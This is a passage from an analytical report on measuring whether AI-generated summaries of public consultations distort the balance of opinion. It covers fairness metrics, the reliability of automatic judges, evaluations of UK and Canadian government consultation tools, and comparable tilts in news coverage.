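The auditors start by labelling every source opinion by stance and strength, for example from -2 (strongly against) to 2 (strongly for). They can label a few hundred responses by hand and have a model label the rest once they know its error rate. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to reduce each film review to pairs such as "plot, negative". This format would suit consultation responses, which often praise one part of a proposal and attack another, but auditors would have to add the strength of each opinion.

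The auditors then split the overview into single claims and label each one on the same scale. "Some residents want the charge scrapped, while others want exemptions for carers" contains a strong opinion and a mild one, so it needs two labels. They also link each claim to the responses that support it. Without these links, they couldn't tell whether a fall in strong opposition came from the model leaving out strong opponents or rewording their views mildly.

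Finally, the auditors compare the distribution of labels at every stage: a population survey, the responses, the texts the system selected, the model's draft and the version officials approved. If the distribution changes between two neighbouring stages, the step between them caused the change.

### Means and distances

The simplest measure is the gap in mean sentiment, which is the overview's mean score minus the sources' mean score. In the opening example, the 1,000 responses fell into groups of 100, 150, 250, 300 and 200, ordered from strongly against to strongly for, so their mean is 0.35. The ten-sentence overview gave these groups 3, 1, 1, 2 and 3 sentences, so its mean is 0.10. The gap of -0.25 correctly shows a shift towards opposition.

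Suppose another model writes twenty sentences about the same responses, split 5, 2, 2, 3 and 8. The mean is again 0.35, so the gap is zero, but extreme opinions fill 65 per cent of this overview instead of 30 per cent. Mean sentiment can miss polarisation bias completely because the added strong opposition and strong support cancel out.

Measures that compare whole distributions avoid this. Let *p* be a position's share of the sources, *q* its share of the overview and *m* the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, summed over all positions, is:

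JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

The measure is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all, but it ignores the order of the positions. If every respondent were mildly against the charge, an overview that described them all as strongly against it would score 1, and so would one that described them all as strongly in favour.

The Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. It measures how much opinion would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. If *P* and *Q* are running totals of the shares, starting from "strongly against", the formula is:

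W = Σ |*P* - *Q*|

The running totals are 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.80 for the responses, and 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70 for the ten-sentence overview. Both end at 1, so the last step adds nothing. The differences of 0.20, 0.15, 0 and 0.10 add up to 0.45.

The table adds a third, mild overview, which leaves out extreme opinions altogether.

| Text | Split | Mean | Extreme share | JSD | Wasserstein distance | Highest minus lowest share |
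|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100, 150, 250, 300, 200 | 0.35 | 30% | | | 0.20 |
| Ten-sentence overview | 3, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0.10 | 60% | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Twenty-sentence overview | 5, 2, 2, 3, 8 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Mild overview | 0, 2, 4, 4, 0 | 0.20 | 0% | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The mild overview removes extreme opinions and the original ten-sentence overview doubles their share, yet both have the same Wasserstein distance. An audit that published only the distance could therefore support opposite conclusions. It should also publish the share of each position.

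Short overviews can also have large distances by chance. Ten responses drawn at random from the 1,000 would have an average Wasserstein distance of about 0.40 from the full set, so 0.45 is unremarkable for a ten-sentence overview. For twenty responses the average is about 0.29, well below the twenty-sentence overview's 0.50. The share of extreme opinions is a sharper test here. Random draws would produce at least 13 extreme opinions out of 20 only about once in 800 draws, and at least six out of ten about once in 21.

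### Fairness scores in published studies

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, use the terms "ratio fairness" and "equal fairness" for what are here the proportional and equal standards. Their Unfair Error Rate averages how far each of *r* groups falls short of its share of the sources:

UER = (1/*r*) Σ max(0, *p* - *q*)

A second score, the Binary Unfair Rate, is the percentage of summaries in which at least one group gets less than 80 per cent of its source share. GPT-4 failed this test on about three quarters of its summaries of Amazon reviews, which the researchers grouped by star rating. That doesn't show whether angry customers got too little space or too much, because a shortfall for any rating counts as a failure. The Unfair Error Rate has the same weakness, since it is 0.06 for both the ten-sentence overview and the mild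 one.

Huang and colleagues calculate fairness differently in FairNews. For Equal Fairness, a classifier labels each sentence of a summary left, centre or right. The score is the largest share of sentences minus the smallest, so lower is better. This tests only the equal standard, so a perfectly proportional summary of unequal sources gets a poor score. In the table above, the responses themselves have a gap of 0.20, the same as the overview that doubles the extremes.

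The 13 models' average gaps on FairNews ranged from 0.48 to 0.61. Chance explains part of this gap. If a summary had 16 sentences and each was equally likely to be left, centre or right, the gap would still average about 0.25.

Ratio Fairness is the Wasserstein distance between the mix of publisher labels in the input and the classifier's output for the whole summary. It treats the classifier's confidence as a share of the content. If the classifier is 90 per cent confident that a summary leans right, the summary counts as 90 per cent right-leaning, even if it leans only slightly to the right throughout.

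The distance also can't distinguish polarisation from a partisan tilt. Suppose the sources are one third left, one third centre and one third right. A summary that is half left and half right, with no centre, scores 0.33, and so does one that is 17 per cent left, 33 per cent centre and 50 per cent right. The finding that the centre nearly disappears therefore rests on the separate left, centre and right shares that Huang and colleagues published, not on the Ratio Fairness score.

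One of their examples shows why sentiment is a poor substitute for stance. Rudy Giuliani, Donald Trump's lawyer, had attacked the jailing of Trump's former campaign chairman in heated language, which was reduced in a summary to a calm statement that he criticised the judge's decision. The share of neutral sentences rose from 38 per cent in the articles to 44 per cent in the summary. But the sentiment classifier scored Giuliani's criticism of the judge as negative towards Giuliani, so his portrayal went from 7 per cent negative in the articles to 50 per cent in the summary. A consultation overview consists almost entirely of sentences reporting that someone criticised or welcomed something, so this error could affect most of it.

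### Coverage instead of counts

Counting sentences is also a problem when many people make the same point. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two thirds of the reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the negative third covers four. A summary that follows the proportional standard has to repeat the praise or drop some of the complaints. A single sentence about what "most" people think can also report the views of hundreds.

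Li and colleagues instead measure how much of the summary each document supports. They split the summary into simple statements and remove duplicates. For each pair of document and statement, a model then estimates the probability that the document implies the statement. A document's coverage is its average probability over all the statements. If *c* is the mean coverage of all documents and *cₖ* the mean for group *k*, then with *K* groups:

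Equal Coverage = (1/*K*) Σ |*cₖ* - *c*|

A lower score means fairer coverage. If there are as many opponents as supporters, and average coverage is 0.26 for opponents' responses and 0.14 for supporters', the overall mean is 0.20 and the score is 0.06.

Equal Coverage has no direction, so Li and colleagues added a measure for many summaries together. For each document, they subtract the mean coverage in its own set from the document's coverage. They then average these differences over all documents of group *k* in the collection, which gives *Dₖ*:

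Coverage Parity = (1/*K*) Σ |*Dₖ*|

If one overview favours opponents and the next favours supporters by the same amount, Equal Coverage is still 0.06 but Coverage Parity is zero. A positive *Dₖ* means the system generally over-represents group *k*. In a small test, human ratings matched Equal Coverage on 17 of the 25 review summaries where it disagreed with a proportional measure.

Results for 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, only partly support the case for inflation. Every model over-represented negative Amazon reviews more than any other group of reviews. Given news articles for and against a claim, every model favoured those against it, but given tweets, every model favoured the supportive ones. In political tweets, the centre lost the most representation, but in news the left lost the most with all 13 models, and the centre gained the most with three. The news articles came from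 the collection by Baly and colleagues, which also supplied the training data for the FairNews classifier. The models and articles differed from those in FairNews, so the method of measurement may not be the only reason for the conflicting results, but under-representation of the centre is clearly not a general finding about news.

The differences on Amazon were also small. Coverage Parity ranged from 0.008 to 0.022. Summaries made of randomly chosen sentences scored 0.008, again with negative reviews gaining most, and Llama 2 70B did no worse.

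The mix of reviews mattered more. Across the six models in Li and colleagues' results, coverage of negative reviews was 0.023 to 0.042 above average when they dominated the input. Coverage of positive reviews ranged from 0.003 below average to 0.014 above it when they dominated. So models tended to favour the majority, but more strongly when it was negative. A test using mostly unpopular products would exaggerate the negative tilt, so Li and colleagues included equal numbers of sets dominated by each kind of review.

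Coverage can't detect softening, however. A response that demands the end of the road charge implies that "some residents have concerns", so its author counts as represented even if the overview includes only that statement and no stronger opposition.

### Controls

An audit should run the same classifier on the sources and the overview. Huang and colleagues did this for sentiment but not for political leaning. Using the same classifier is still not enough if it handles the two kinds of text differently. Suppose it recognises strong opposition in 90 per cent of the responses that express it, but in only 60 per cent of such claims in the overview, because the overview is more polite. A perfectly proportional overview would then appear to under-represent strong opposition by a third. Human readers therefore need to check samples of both.

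Better training helps only to a limited extent. Baly and colleagues trained their classifier to ignore house style, which raised its accuracy on unfamiliar outlets from 37 to 51 per cent. With information about the outlets' Twitter followers it reached 72 per cent, but overviews have no followers, so this information can't be used to classify them.

Human readers seem to agree more when they count facts than when they judge a whole summary. Zhang and colleagues' annotators first checked the individual facts in a summary and counted how many came from each group. Their agreement was 0.69, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 when they rated the fairness of whole summaries. The two figures come from different statistics, so the comparison is rough, but it supports asking people to label individual claims.

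Comparisons also need equal numbers of texts on each side, whereas the Weibo study compared about nine posts with one summary. Auditors can draw many random sets of responses, each with as many responses as the overview has claims, to see how much the results vary by chance.

Because models choose words partly at random, the same instructions produce a different overview each time. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* used three summaries for each input, and Huang and colleagues made four runs with the articles in different orders. Repeated runs show whether a tilt is stable, but even thirty overviews of one consultation are weak evidence about the next, so an audit needs many consultations as well as many runs.

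As a last control, auditors should record the quantity word in each claim, such as "many" or "some", and the share of responses that support it. *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (2023) points out that common checks of faithfulness accept a claim if a single review supports it. By that test, "many residents want the charge scrapped" is accurate if one resident does. If "many" means 10 per cent for objections but 40 per cent for praise, the overview exaggerates opposition even when each side has the right number of sentences.

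Auditors can test an automatic measure by changing "a few" to "most" in a finished overview. If the score stays the same, the measure isn't sensitive to quantity. Percentages are easier to check. DeliberationBank instructed models to use them for any statistics, so auditors could compare each figure directly with the labelled opinions.

### How far to trust automatic judges

Reading thousands of responses beside every overview is slow, so researchers often use language models as judges. In DeliberationBank, models received one person's opinion and a summary, and rated the summary on the same questions that the person had answered. General models' ratings never correlated above 0.4 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Showing the models a few examples helped slightly on one question, how well the summary represented the person's view, where GPT-5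 reached 0.42. A judge that the researchers trained for the task on 3,600 sets of human ratings reached about 0.48 overall, which accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in people's ratings.

Some of the shortfall may come from inconsistent human ratings, which no judge can predict well. Only one person rated each summary from the standpoint of a given opinion, so the data can't show how consistent the ratings are.

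Automatic judges do better when the question has a definite answer. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, built 370 summaries of political articles, each containing a known number of the main points. A small model's ratings of coverage correlated at 0.71 with the true figures. When the task was to pick the better of two summaries, though, the model was right 74 per cent of the time, while BERTScore, an older measure, was right 82 per cent of the time. BLEURT, another older measure, was barely better than guessing. A judge may therefore be good enough to check whether an overview mentions hospital patients, but not whether those patients would feel represented by it.

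A weak judge can still detect a small difference between groups because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of ratings, but errors that affect one group more than another do not cancel out. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, the correlations of DeliberationBank's judge fell to between 0.05 and 0.23.

This casts some doubt on the finding that summaries under-represent unusual opinions. Such opinions differ from most opinions in the judge's training data. If the judge misses a rare argument that a summary includes, it will wrongly report that the opinion is under-represented. The comparison with random groups can't rule this out, because those groups consist mostly of ordinary opinions. Asking people with unusual opinions to rate the summaries would settle the question.

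Similar caution applies to rankings of models. The judge's ranking of five models by representativeness correlated at 0.60 with the human ranking. Two random rankings of five models would agree at least that well about one time in six.

### Which measures can test which view

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in mean sentiment | A net shift towards opposition or support | Polarisation, because the two ends can cancel |
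| Jensen-Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance | Whether opinion shifted more than chance would explain | Either inflation or softening as the cause of a large distance |
| Equal Fairness | Whether sides got equal room | Any of the four views, if the sources are unequal |
| Ratio Fairness | Whether the mix of party leanings changed | Inflation or softening of extreme opinions |
| Equal Coverage | Whether one overview covers groups unequally | A consistent tilt in either direction, because it has no sign |
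| Coverage Parity | Which groups a system favours across many overviews | Softer wording |

If a summariser inflates negative and extreme opinions, those opinions should make up a larger share of its draft than of its input. If their shares don't rise over many consultations, that system doesn't inflate them, whereas a mean gap of zero would leave the question open. To test for softening, auditors need the links between claims and responses so they can see whether strong responses became mild claims. Coverage Parity can be used to test the related claim about majorities if the groups are common and rare opinions.

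It can also test for a tilt by party, language or speaking order if auditors compare opinions of equal strength. Otherwise, a system that dropped all extreme speeches would seem biased against whichever party made most of them.

Comparing an overview with its sources cannot confirm that the tilt was already in the sources. A close match shows only that the model added little tilt, and the sources might be representative. Confirming that they were tilted requires a survey of the population. Even if the survey showed that opponents were twice as likely to contribute to the sources, the model could have doubled their share again.

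## What evaluations of government consultation tools show

The closest evidence on real policy overviews comes from governments that have tested their own tools on live consultations. In one British test, 125 people checked 87,738 responses. The scores are high, but they mostly measure how accurately the software assigns themes to responses, which happens before anyone writes an overview. Canada put model-written text into a published summary, and critics there complained of a false consensus, not of exaggerated conflict.

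### How Consult sorts responses

The Incubator for AI, a team in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult, which runs on the ThemeFinder package. According to *Consult*, DSIT's May 2025 public record of the tool, a model (then GPT-4o) first labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then lists the themes in batches of responses that share a position. This should help a small opposition, because the model doesn't process its reasons in the same batch as the majority's. Next, the model merges similar themes and rewords them to remove any stance. DSIT's examples, for a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

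Officials then edit and approve the list, with example responses beside each theme. Finally, in the mapping step, the model rereads every response and attaches all the themes that apply. A dashboard shows how often each theme occurs.

The neutral wording of the labels makes bias hard to detect. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which used Consult in its review of the water sector in England and Wales, reported that 19 per cent of 361 answers to one question mentioned nationalisation. Most of these respondents probably wanted it, but the label would also fit someone who warned against it.

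Officials need the agree-or-disagree labels to tell which side respondents took. The tool's labels matched a senior adviser's judgement about 85 per cent of the time, roughly as often as other officials' labels did. Errors at that rate would make the smaller side look larger than it is, even if they were equally likely on both sides. If 80 per cent of respondents support a plan and the tool mislabels 15 per cent of each side, opposition appears to be 29 per cent instead of 20, a representation ratio of 1.45. Human coders with the same error rate would inflate opposition just as much.

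### Consult's results

The evaluators scored the mapping step with F1, which combines precision (here, the share of the tool's labels that reviewers accept) and recall (the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer thinks a response mentions themes A and C but the tool assigns only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The evaluators calculated F1 for each response and averaged the results.

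Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew about 2,000 responses (*Consult Evaluation*, 2025). The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives the results for the water review. The largest test covered reforms to disability benefits (Incubator for AI, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025).

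| Consultation | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1 between reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | not measured |
| Water | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

In the Scottish test, reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. Their corrections moved most themes by about one place or less in the ranking by frequency. Makinson and colleagues called the rankings near-identical, and on the question they chose as an illustration, no theme moved more than one place. But a theme's share can change a lot even when its rank barely changes. The table shows five of that question's ten themes, with representation ratios calculated from each theme's share of all labels.

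| Theme | Consult's count | Reviewers' count | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 | 1.36 |
| B | 277 | 329 | 0.90 |
| C | 109 | 142 | 0.82 |
| G | 41 | 57 | 0.77 |
| J | 6 | 10 | 0.64 |

Consult ranked theme A first, but the reviewers ranked theme B first. An official who wrote "the most common concern was A" would have been wrong, even though the two rankings were nearly the same. Makinson and colleagues identify the themes only by letter, so readers can't tell whether the difference gave more prominence to supporters or opponents.

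The reviewers also used the label "Other" 793 times, compared with Consult's 47. They did so partly because they needed somewhere to put negative responses, which suggests that a list of neutral themes can lack a theme for plain opposition. In other cases, they had found a theme that wasn't on the list. Most of these missing themes had been on Consult's original long list and were lost when it was shortened.

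In the benefits test, the evaluators compared rankings only for themes that occurred in at least 5 per cent of responses, arguing that rarer themes affect the overall interpretation less. This excludes many of the minority opinions that an overview is most likely to omit. Reviewers added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498, so Consult missed themes more often than it wrongly assigned them. The evaluators did not report whether the missed themes came mainly from supporters or opponents. They compared respondents with and without a disability and found almost the same F1 for both (0.819 and 0.815). Comparing supporters and opponents in the same way would have tested for a negative tilt.

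### Whether Consult outperforms people

The claim that Consult agrees with people more than they agree with each other is weaker than it looks, because reviewers in the benefits test started from Consult's labels and changed those they disagreed with. Two people who edit the same draft independently will usually each stay closer to the draft than to the other's version. If each leaves the labels unchanged for 73 per cent of responses, as reviewers did in the test's second phase, both will do so for only about 53 per cent, and they can agree on the rest only by making identical changes.

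The two F1 scores also came from different phases. The evaluators first measured agreement between people, then let policy experts suggest changes to the themes, and then calculated Consult's 0.816. Scores on a separate set of responses from a campaign show how much this might matter. In the first phase, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, Consult scored 0.86. Clearer themes would have helped people agree too, but the evaluators did not measure human agreement again.

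For the water review, the UK government reported that Consult agreed with one or both groups of experts almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. Matching either of two groups is easier than matching one particular group. A third group of people who agreed with each expert group 55 per cent of the time could match at least one of them up to 77.5 per cent of the time.

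Consult sorted the responses to the Independent Water Commission in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Of the 50,114 responses, 48,345 came through four campaigns, so even perfect labels would mostly have described the opinions of people whom campaigners had mobilised.

### How a high F1 can hide a tilt

Suppose 800 responses mention a theme that supports a road charge and 200 mention one that opposes it, with one theme per response. The tool misses half of the opposing mentions and makes no other error. All 900 labels it attaches are correct, so precision is 1. It finds 900 of the 1,000 mentions, so recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.95. If F1 is averaged by response, as in the Consult tests, the score is 0.90. Yet the opposing share of mentions falls from 20 per cent in the responses to 11 per cent in the tool's output.

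Errors in the other direction can score just as well:

| Error | F1, all labels together | F1, averaged by response | Opposing share of mentions | Representation ratio of opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 100 opposing mentions | 0.95 | 0.90 | 11% | 0.56 |
| Misses 100 supporting mentions | 0.95 | 0.90 | 22% | 1.11 |
| Wrongly adds the opposing theme to 100 supporters | 0.95 | 0.97 | 27% | 1.36 |

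The tool that inflates opposition most has the best average by response. The supporting theme still ranks first in all three cases, so comparing rankings would not reveal the inflation either. A high F1 limits the number of errors but does not measure which side they favour.

Human checks can correct such errors, but they may become less common. DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced that major consultations would soon use Consult without anyone manually reviewing every response, though officials would still check the themes and could search the sorted responses. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says the team is testing the tool on a small number of live consultations before releasing it more widely.

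F1 also does not test the finished overview. When the Incubator for AI evaluated the tool on 800 responses about digital inclusion, officials still had to read every response to write the full report. Even with accurate counts, an official could give one theme four paragraphs and another a single clause. *When Models Disagree* (2026), on analysing public comments, adds that a model can classify positions accurately while systematically misrepresenting the arguments behind them.

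### The Consultation Analysis Tool

The Department for Transport built its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research. Several runs of Google's Gemini models independently look for themes, and another step merges the results. Each run receives the responses in a different random order, which should reduce any bias toward those at the beginning or end of a file. After officials review the list of themes, several model runs label each response with the themes it mentions, and a label counts only if a majority of runs give it. Officials can also request separate themes for people who agree and disagree with a proposal, which would make it easier to see which side raised a concern.

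The department ran blind tests of the tool, in which people analysed the responses without seeing its output, and live tests, in which they started from that output and corrected it.

| Measure | Blind tests | Live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 for attaching themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The department acknowledges that people in the live tests may have been reluctant to depart from the tool's suggestions. The gap between the live and blind results doesn't measure that reluctance exactly, because the two kinds of test used different questions and the department improved the tool between some of them. The blind results are still the better guide to what the tool does unaided, and they offer a fairer comparison with people than the Consult tests do. Agreement was measured on kappa, a scale that allows for chance agreement and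 on which 1 is perfect. On 8,598 responses, mostly coded by crowd workers, the coders' agreement with one another was 0.52, and the tool's agreement with them was 0.56.

In the blind mapping tests, precision was 0.71 and recall 0.90, which implies that the tool attached roughly a quarter more labels than people did. The extra labels would not change the balance of opinion if they fell evenly on all themes, but the department's breakdown by question doesn't show whether they did. In the live tests, reviewers sometimes found that the tool had inferred too much from a response or misclassified its sentiment, but the department did not count these errors by direction. The confidence intervals in the tool's results measure only how much a theme's share would vary between samples of responses, so a theme that the tool consistently attaches too often could have a narrow interval around the wrong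 figure.

The department also used about 1,200 people's answers to three questions to check whether accuracy depended on the respondent's age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or main language. Together these characteristics explained about 0.1 per cent of the variation in F1, and the largest difference between groups was about 0.03. This suggests that accuracy did not differ greatly between the groups tested. But the respondents all came from an online research panel, and only 11 were 70 or older. The check also covered only the mapping step and did not compare supporters with opponents.

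### Canada's AI strategy consultation

In October 2025, the Canadian ministry Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) asked the public 26 questions about a new national AI strategy. Over 11,300 respondents gave more than 64,600 answers in 30 days. The ministry published its summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy*, in February 2026.

ISED used survey software and a pipeline of four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned the answers, sorted them into themes and subthemes, and classified them by sentiment. Staff reviewed the results at several stages to ensure "at least a 90% success rate" in assigning answers to categories. If each answer had one category, a 90% rate would allow up to about 6,460 errors, and ISED did not report whether the errors favoured one side. Officials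 then paraphrased some of the pipeline's text in the summary and copied some of it directly. They applied the same approach to 32 reports from a task force of 28 experts.

The summary includes criticism. ISED described stakeholders as divided between optimism and scepticism, and wrote that many respondents warned of an AI bubble and wanted strict regulation of generative AI. But it gave no figures for how many held each opinion. In the conclusion, ISED wrote of a "general consensus" that public trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, and cautioned that the conclusion did not give a detailed view of the consultation.

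In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, accused the Canadian government of making experts appear to agree more than they did. His criticism concerns the government's treatment of 32 expert reports, not the public's answers. Geist uploaded the reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement. Compared with what the tools produced, the government's summary seemed to soften blunt advice. Experts had warned that Canada was moving too slowly and was poor at turning research into successful companies. Some wanted rapid regulation of AI, while others feared that broad rules would hold back Canadian firms. According to Geist, the summary replaced such disputes with balanced objectives.

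This comparison is suggestive but not a controlled test. Geist asked the chatbots for disagreements, so their summaries could have exaggerated the conflict. The government's summary also kept some criticism, such as complaints about bureaucracy and "risk-averse purchasing behaviours". A better test would count how many of the 32 reports took each side on a question such as regulation, then check the chatbots' and the government's summaries against that count.

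Teresa Scassa, also a law professor at Ottawa, praised ISED for disclosing its use of AI and publishing the answers and expert reports, which made Geist's criticism possible. But in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, she warned that describing a technical process can create a misleading impression of objectivity, and noted that people put their own spin on summaries too. She found calls for meaningful regulation throughout the summary, but mostly audits, certification and other softer tools in its conclusion, and called this "a rather convenient consensus" for the government. The conclusion mentions strict liability laws, but only for security, and omits the demand for penalties that appears in the section on public trust.

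In *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost similarly argued that the summary as a whole turned conflicting demands into a false consensus, without showing how common each demand was. Attard-Frost also criticised ISED for not explaining its prompts, classification thresholds or review procedures.

### The keyword count

The technology news site BetaKit tried to supply the missing numbers in *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*. The site's journalists listed words related to economic growth, productivity, ethical harms and environmental harms, and used a script to count them in the public's answers. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6 per cent of entries and words about harms in 34.6 per cent. BetaKit concluded that the public was divided.

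A keyword count can show that a subject came up often. Words related to environmental harm appeared in 27 per cent of entries, which would be strong evidence of an omission if the summary had left the subject out. But ISED mentioned environmental concerns repeatedly, so the count doesn't reveal an omission here.

BetaKit's keyword count can't show which side people were on. It treated "ethical" and "privacy" as signs of concern about harm, but a company might use both words to advertise its product. A respondent who wrote that AI would never deliver the promised productivity would count towards the benefits. The count also can't distinguish a mild worry from a demand for a ban.

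Two similar percentages also don't prove that there were two camps, because the same third of entries might mention both benefits and harms. BetaKit's figures suggest that such overlap was common. Ethical harms appeared in 32 per cent of entries and environmental harms in 27 per cent, but harms of any kind appeared in only 34.6 per cent, so at least 24 per cent must have mentioned both ethical and environmental harms. Someone who wants growth with strong safeguards belongs to neither camp, and may hold the opinion that a "consensus" would describe.

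The questions influenced the vocabulary too. Seven of the 26 were about commercialising AI, building successful companies or attracting investment, while three were about safety and public trust. ISED's headings also follow the order of the questionnaire. This explains why adoption of AI by industry and government came second in the list of themes, which was one reason BetaKit suggested that the summary made productivity seem more important than it was.

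BetaKit asked the minister's office for comment and asked how the system weighted responses. A spokesperson pointed to the published summary and data and said the government was working to hear from underrepresented groups, but did not explain the weighting.

### Models, prompts or officials

The models might have softened the experts' disagreements, but they were able to report conflict. The government's section on the public consultation describes a divided response, and Geist's summaries were also AI-generated. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash are small, cheap models that may handle long reports less well than the chatbots Geist used.

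The prompts are a more likely cause. ISED built its pipeline to "identify common themes", while Geist asked for disagreements. A model told to find what 32 reports have in common could correctly write that experts want trustworthy AI and leave out their dispute over how to regulate it. ISED did not publish its prompts, so this is a guess.

Officials were responsible for at least one omission, because they chose not to publish the number of positive and negative answers to each question. Their system had classified the answers by sentiment, so they could have published these counts with a warning about errors. They also approved a conclusion that was milder than parts of the summary before it. To find out whether a model or a person softened the text, researchers would need the prompts and the pipeline's original output as well as the published answers. They could then compare the balance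 of opinion in the answers, the models' text and the final summary.

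## Whether AI overviews tilt more than journalists and human analysts

An official who distrusts an AI overview will usually turn to something people wrote, such as newspaper coverage or a contractor's consultation report. A tilt in the overview therefore matters most if it is larger than the tilt in whatever would replace it. AI overviews also draw on news, because search engines retrieve articles and models are trained partly on them. Researchers have measured the tilts in news in some detail but have much less evidence on consultation reports.

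### Negative words and clicks

The website Upworthy, a pioneer of click-bait, used to show randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story to find out which drew the most clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with about four headlines in each. In a headline of average length (15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. At the average click rate of 1.39 per cent, one more negative word would add about 32 clicks per 100,000 views.

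The headlines in each experiment led to the same story, so the subject can't explain the difference. But a headline can contain negative words without expressing a negative opinion. One about cannabis contained "harm" and "obsess", which both count as negative, although it apparently defended the drug. Upworthy's headlines also contained slightly more positive words than negative ones, so the reward for negativity had not made the site mostly negative.

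People's bodies also seem to respond more to bad news, on average. Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, tested 1,156 people in 17 countries. Participants wore sensors on their fingers while watching seven BBC World News stories, according to the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*. Their skin conductance, which rises with arousal, was higher during negative stories, but the difference was not significant in every country and varied greatly between individuals.

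*Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir* (Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues, 2024) repeated the skin test with 97 people in the Netherlands and four of the videos. The effect was in the same direction as the original but less than half as large, and it was not statistically significant. The result is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or one as large as the original. Participants reported more arousal after the positive videos.

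The closest parallel in AI is preference training, which also rewards the version of a text that people choose. But the people who train a model judge its answer after reading it, while visitors click before reading the story. This may be why the two reward different writing. Krasitskii and colleagues found that preference training made summaries less emotional. A model does not choose stories to win clicks, though it learned from text that people chose and worded to win them.

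The selection stage of a search engine's overview is more exposed to this tilt. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 review, notes that television producers lead with crime and violence because such stories hold an audience. Articles about a road charge may feature the angriest shopkeeper on the street, and an accurate overview would repeat that anger. If the system draws on social media, users have filtered the news again by choosing what to share, and they favour negative articles, as the title of *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* indicates. A consultation file has no such filter, because respondents don't have to compete for readers.

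### Airtime for extreme politicians

Jeremy Padgett, Johanna Dunaway and Joshua Darr used 46,218 transcripts from 2005 to 2013 to examine which members of the US House of Representatives spoke on national television news. They used a standard ideology scale to divide members into five equal groups, from most liberal to most conservative. They report in Nieman Lab's *46,218 news transcripts show ideologically extreme politicians get more airtime* (2021) that the groups at both ends got the most airtime, and that the effect was strongest on the far right.

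This resembles polarisation bias, but the networks differed. CBS gave the most airtime to far-left and left-leaning members, while Fox News and CNN gave more to extreme Republicans than to extreme Democrats, according to The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters. Left-leaning MSNBC seems to have favoured the most conservative members, possibly so that its audience could criticise them. A left-leaning outlet can therefore carry a lot of extreme right-wing opinion, which is another reason to be careful with the publisher labels in FairNews.

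Newspapers may tilt more than AI overviews. Michael Wagner and Mike Gruszczynski studied 242,030 articles in The New York Times from 1993 to 2013. As The Journalist's Resource reported in 2017, the newspaper gave the most extreme House members more than three times as much coverage as moderates, and the most extreme senators more than twice as much. But NBC and CBS mentioned extreme and moderate senators at about the same rate, so not all news coverage tilts toward the extremes.

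Suppose 40 per cent of a chamber's members are extreme, and each gets three times as much coverage as any other member. Extreme members then get two thirds of the coverage, a representation ratio of 1.67, and moderates have a ratio of 0.56. In FairNews, the centre's ratio ranged from 0.12 to 0.67, so most of the models seem to have under-represented the centre more than the coverage in this example under-represents moderates. The comparison is very rough, because the FairNews figures depend on an unreliable classifier and measure the leaning of articles rather than the ideology of politicians. Journalists wrote the articles in FairNews, so any tilt the models added came on top of the journalists' own selection.

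Retrieval is the step in an AI system most like booking a guest, because it determines whose words reach the model. But retrieval software has no audience to entertain and can't invite anyone. Politicians also try to get on air. Padgett, Dunaway and Darr mention a new congressman who said he had built his staff around communications instead of legislation. Part of the airtime gap may therefore reflect which politicians wanted to appear, just as a consultation attracts people with strong feelings.

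### Equal room for unequal sides

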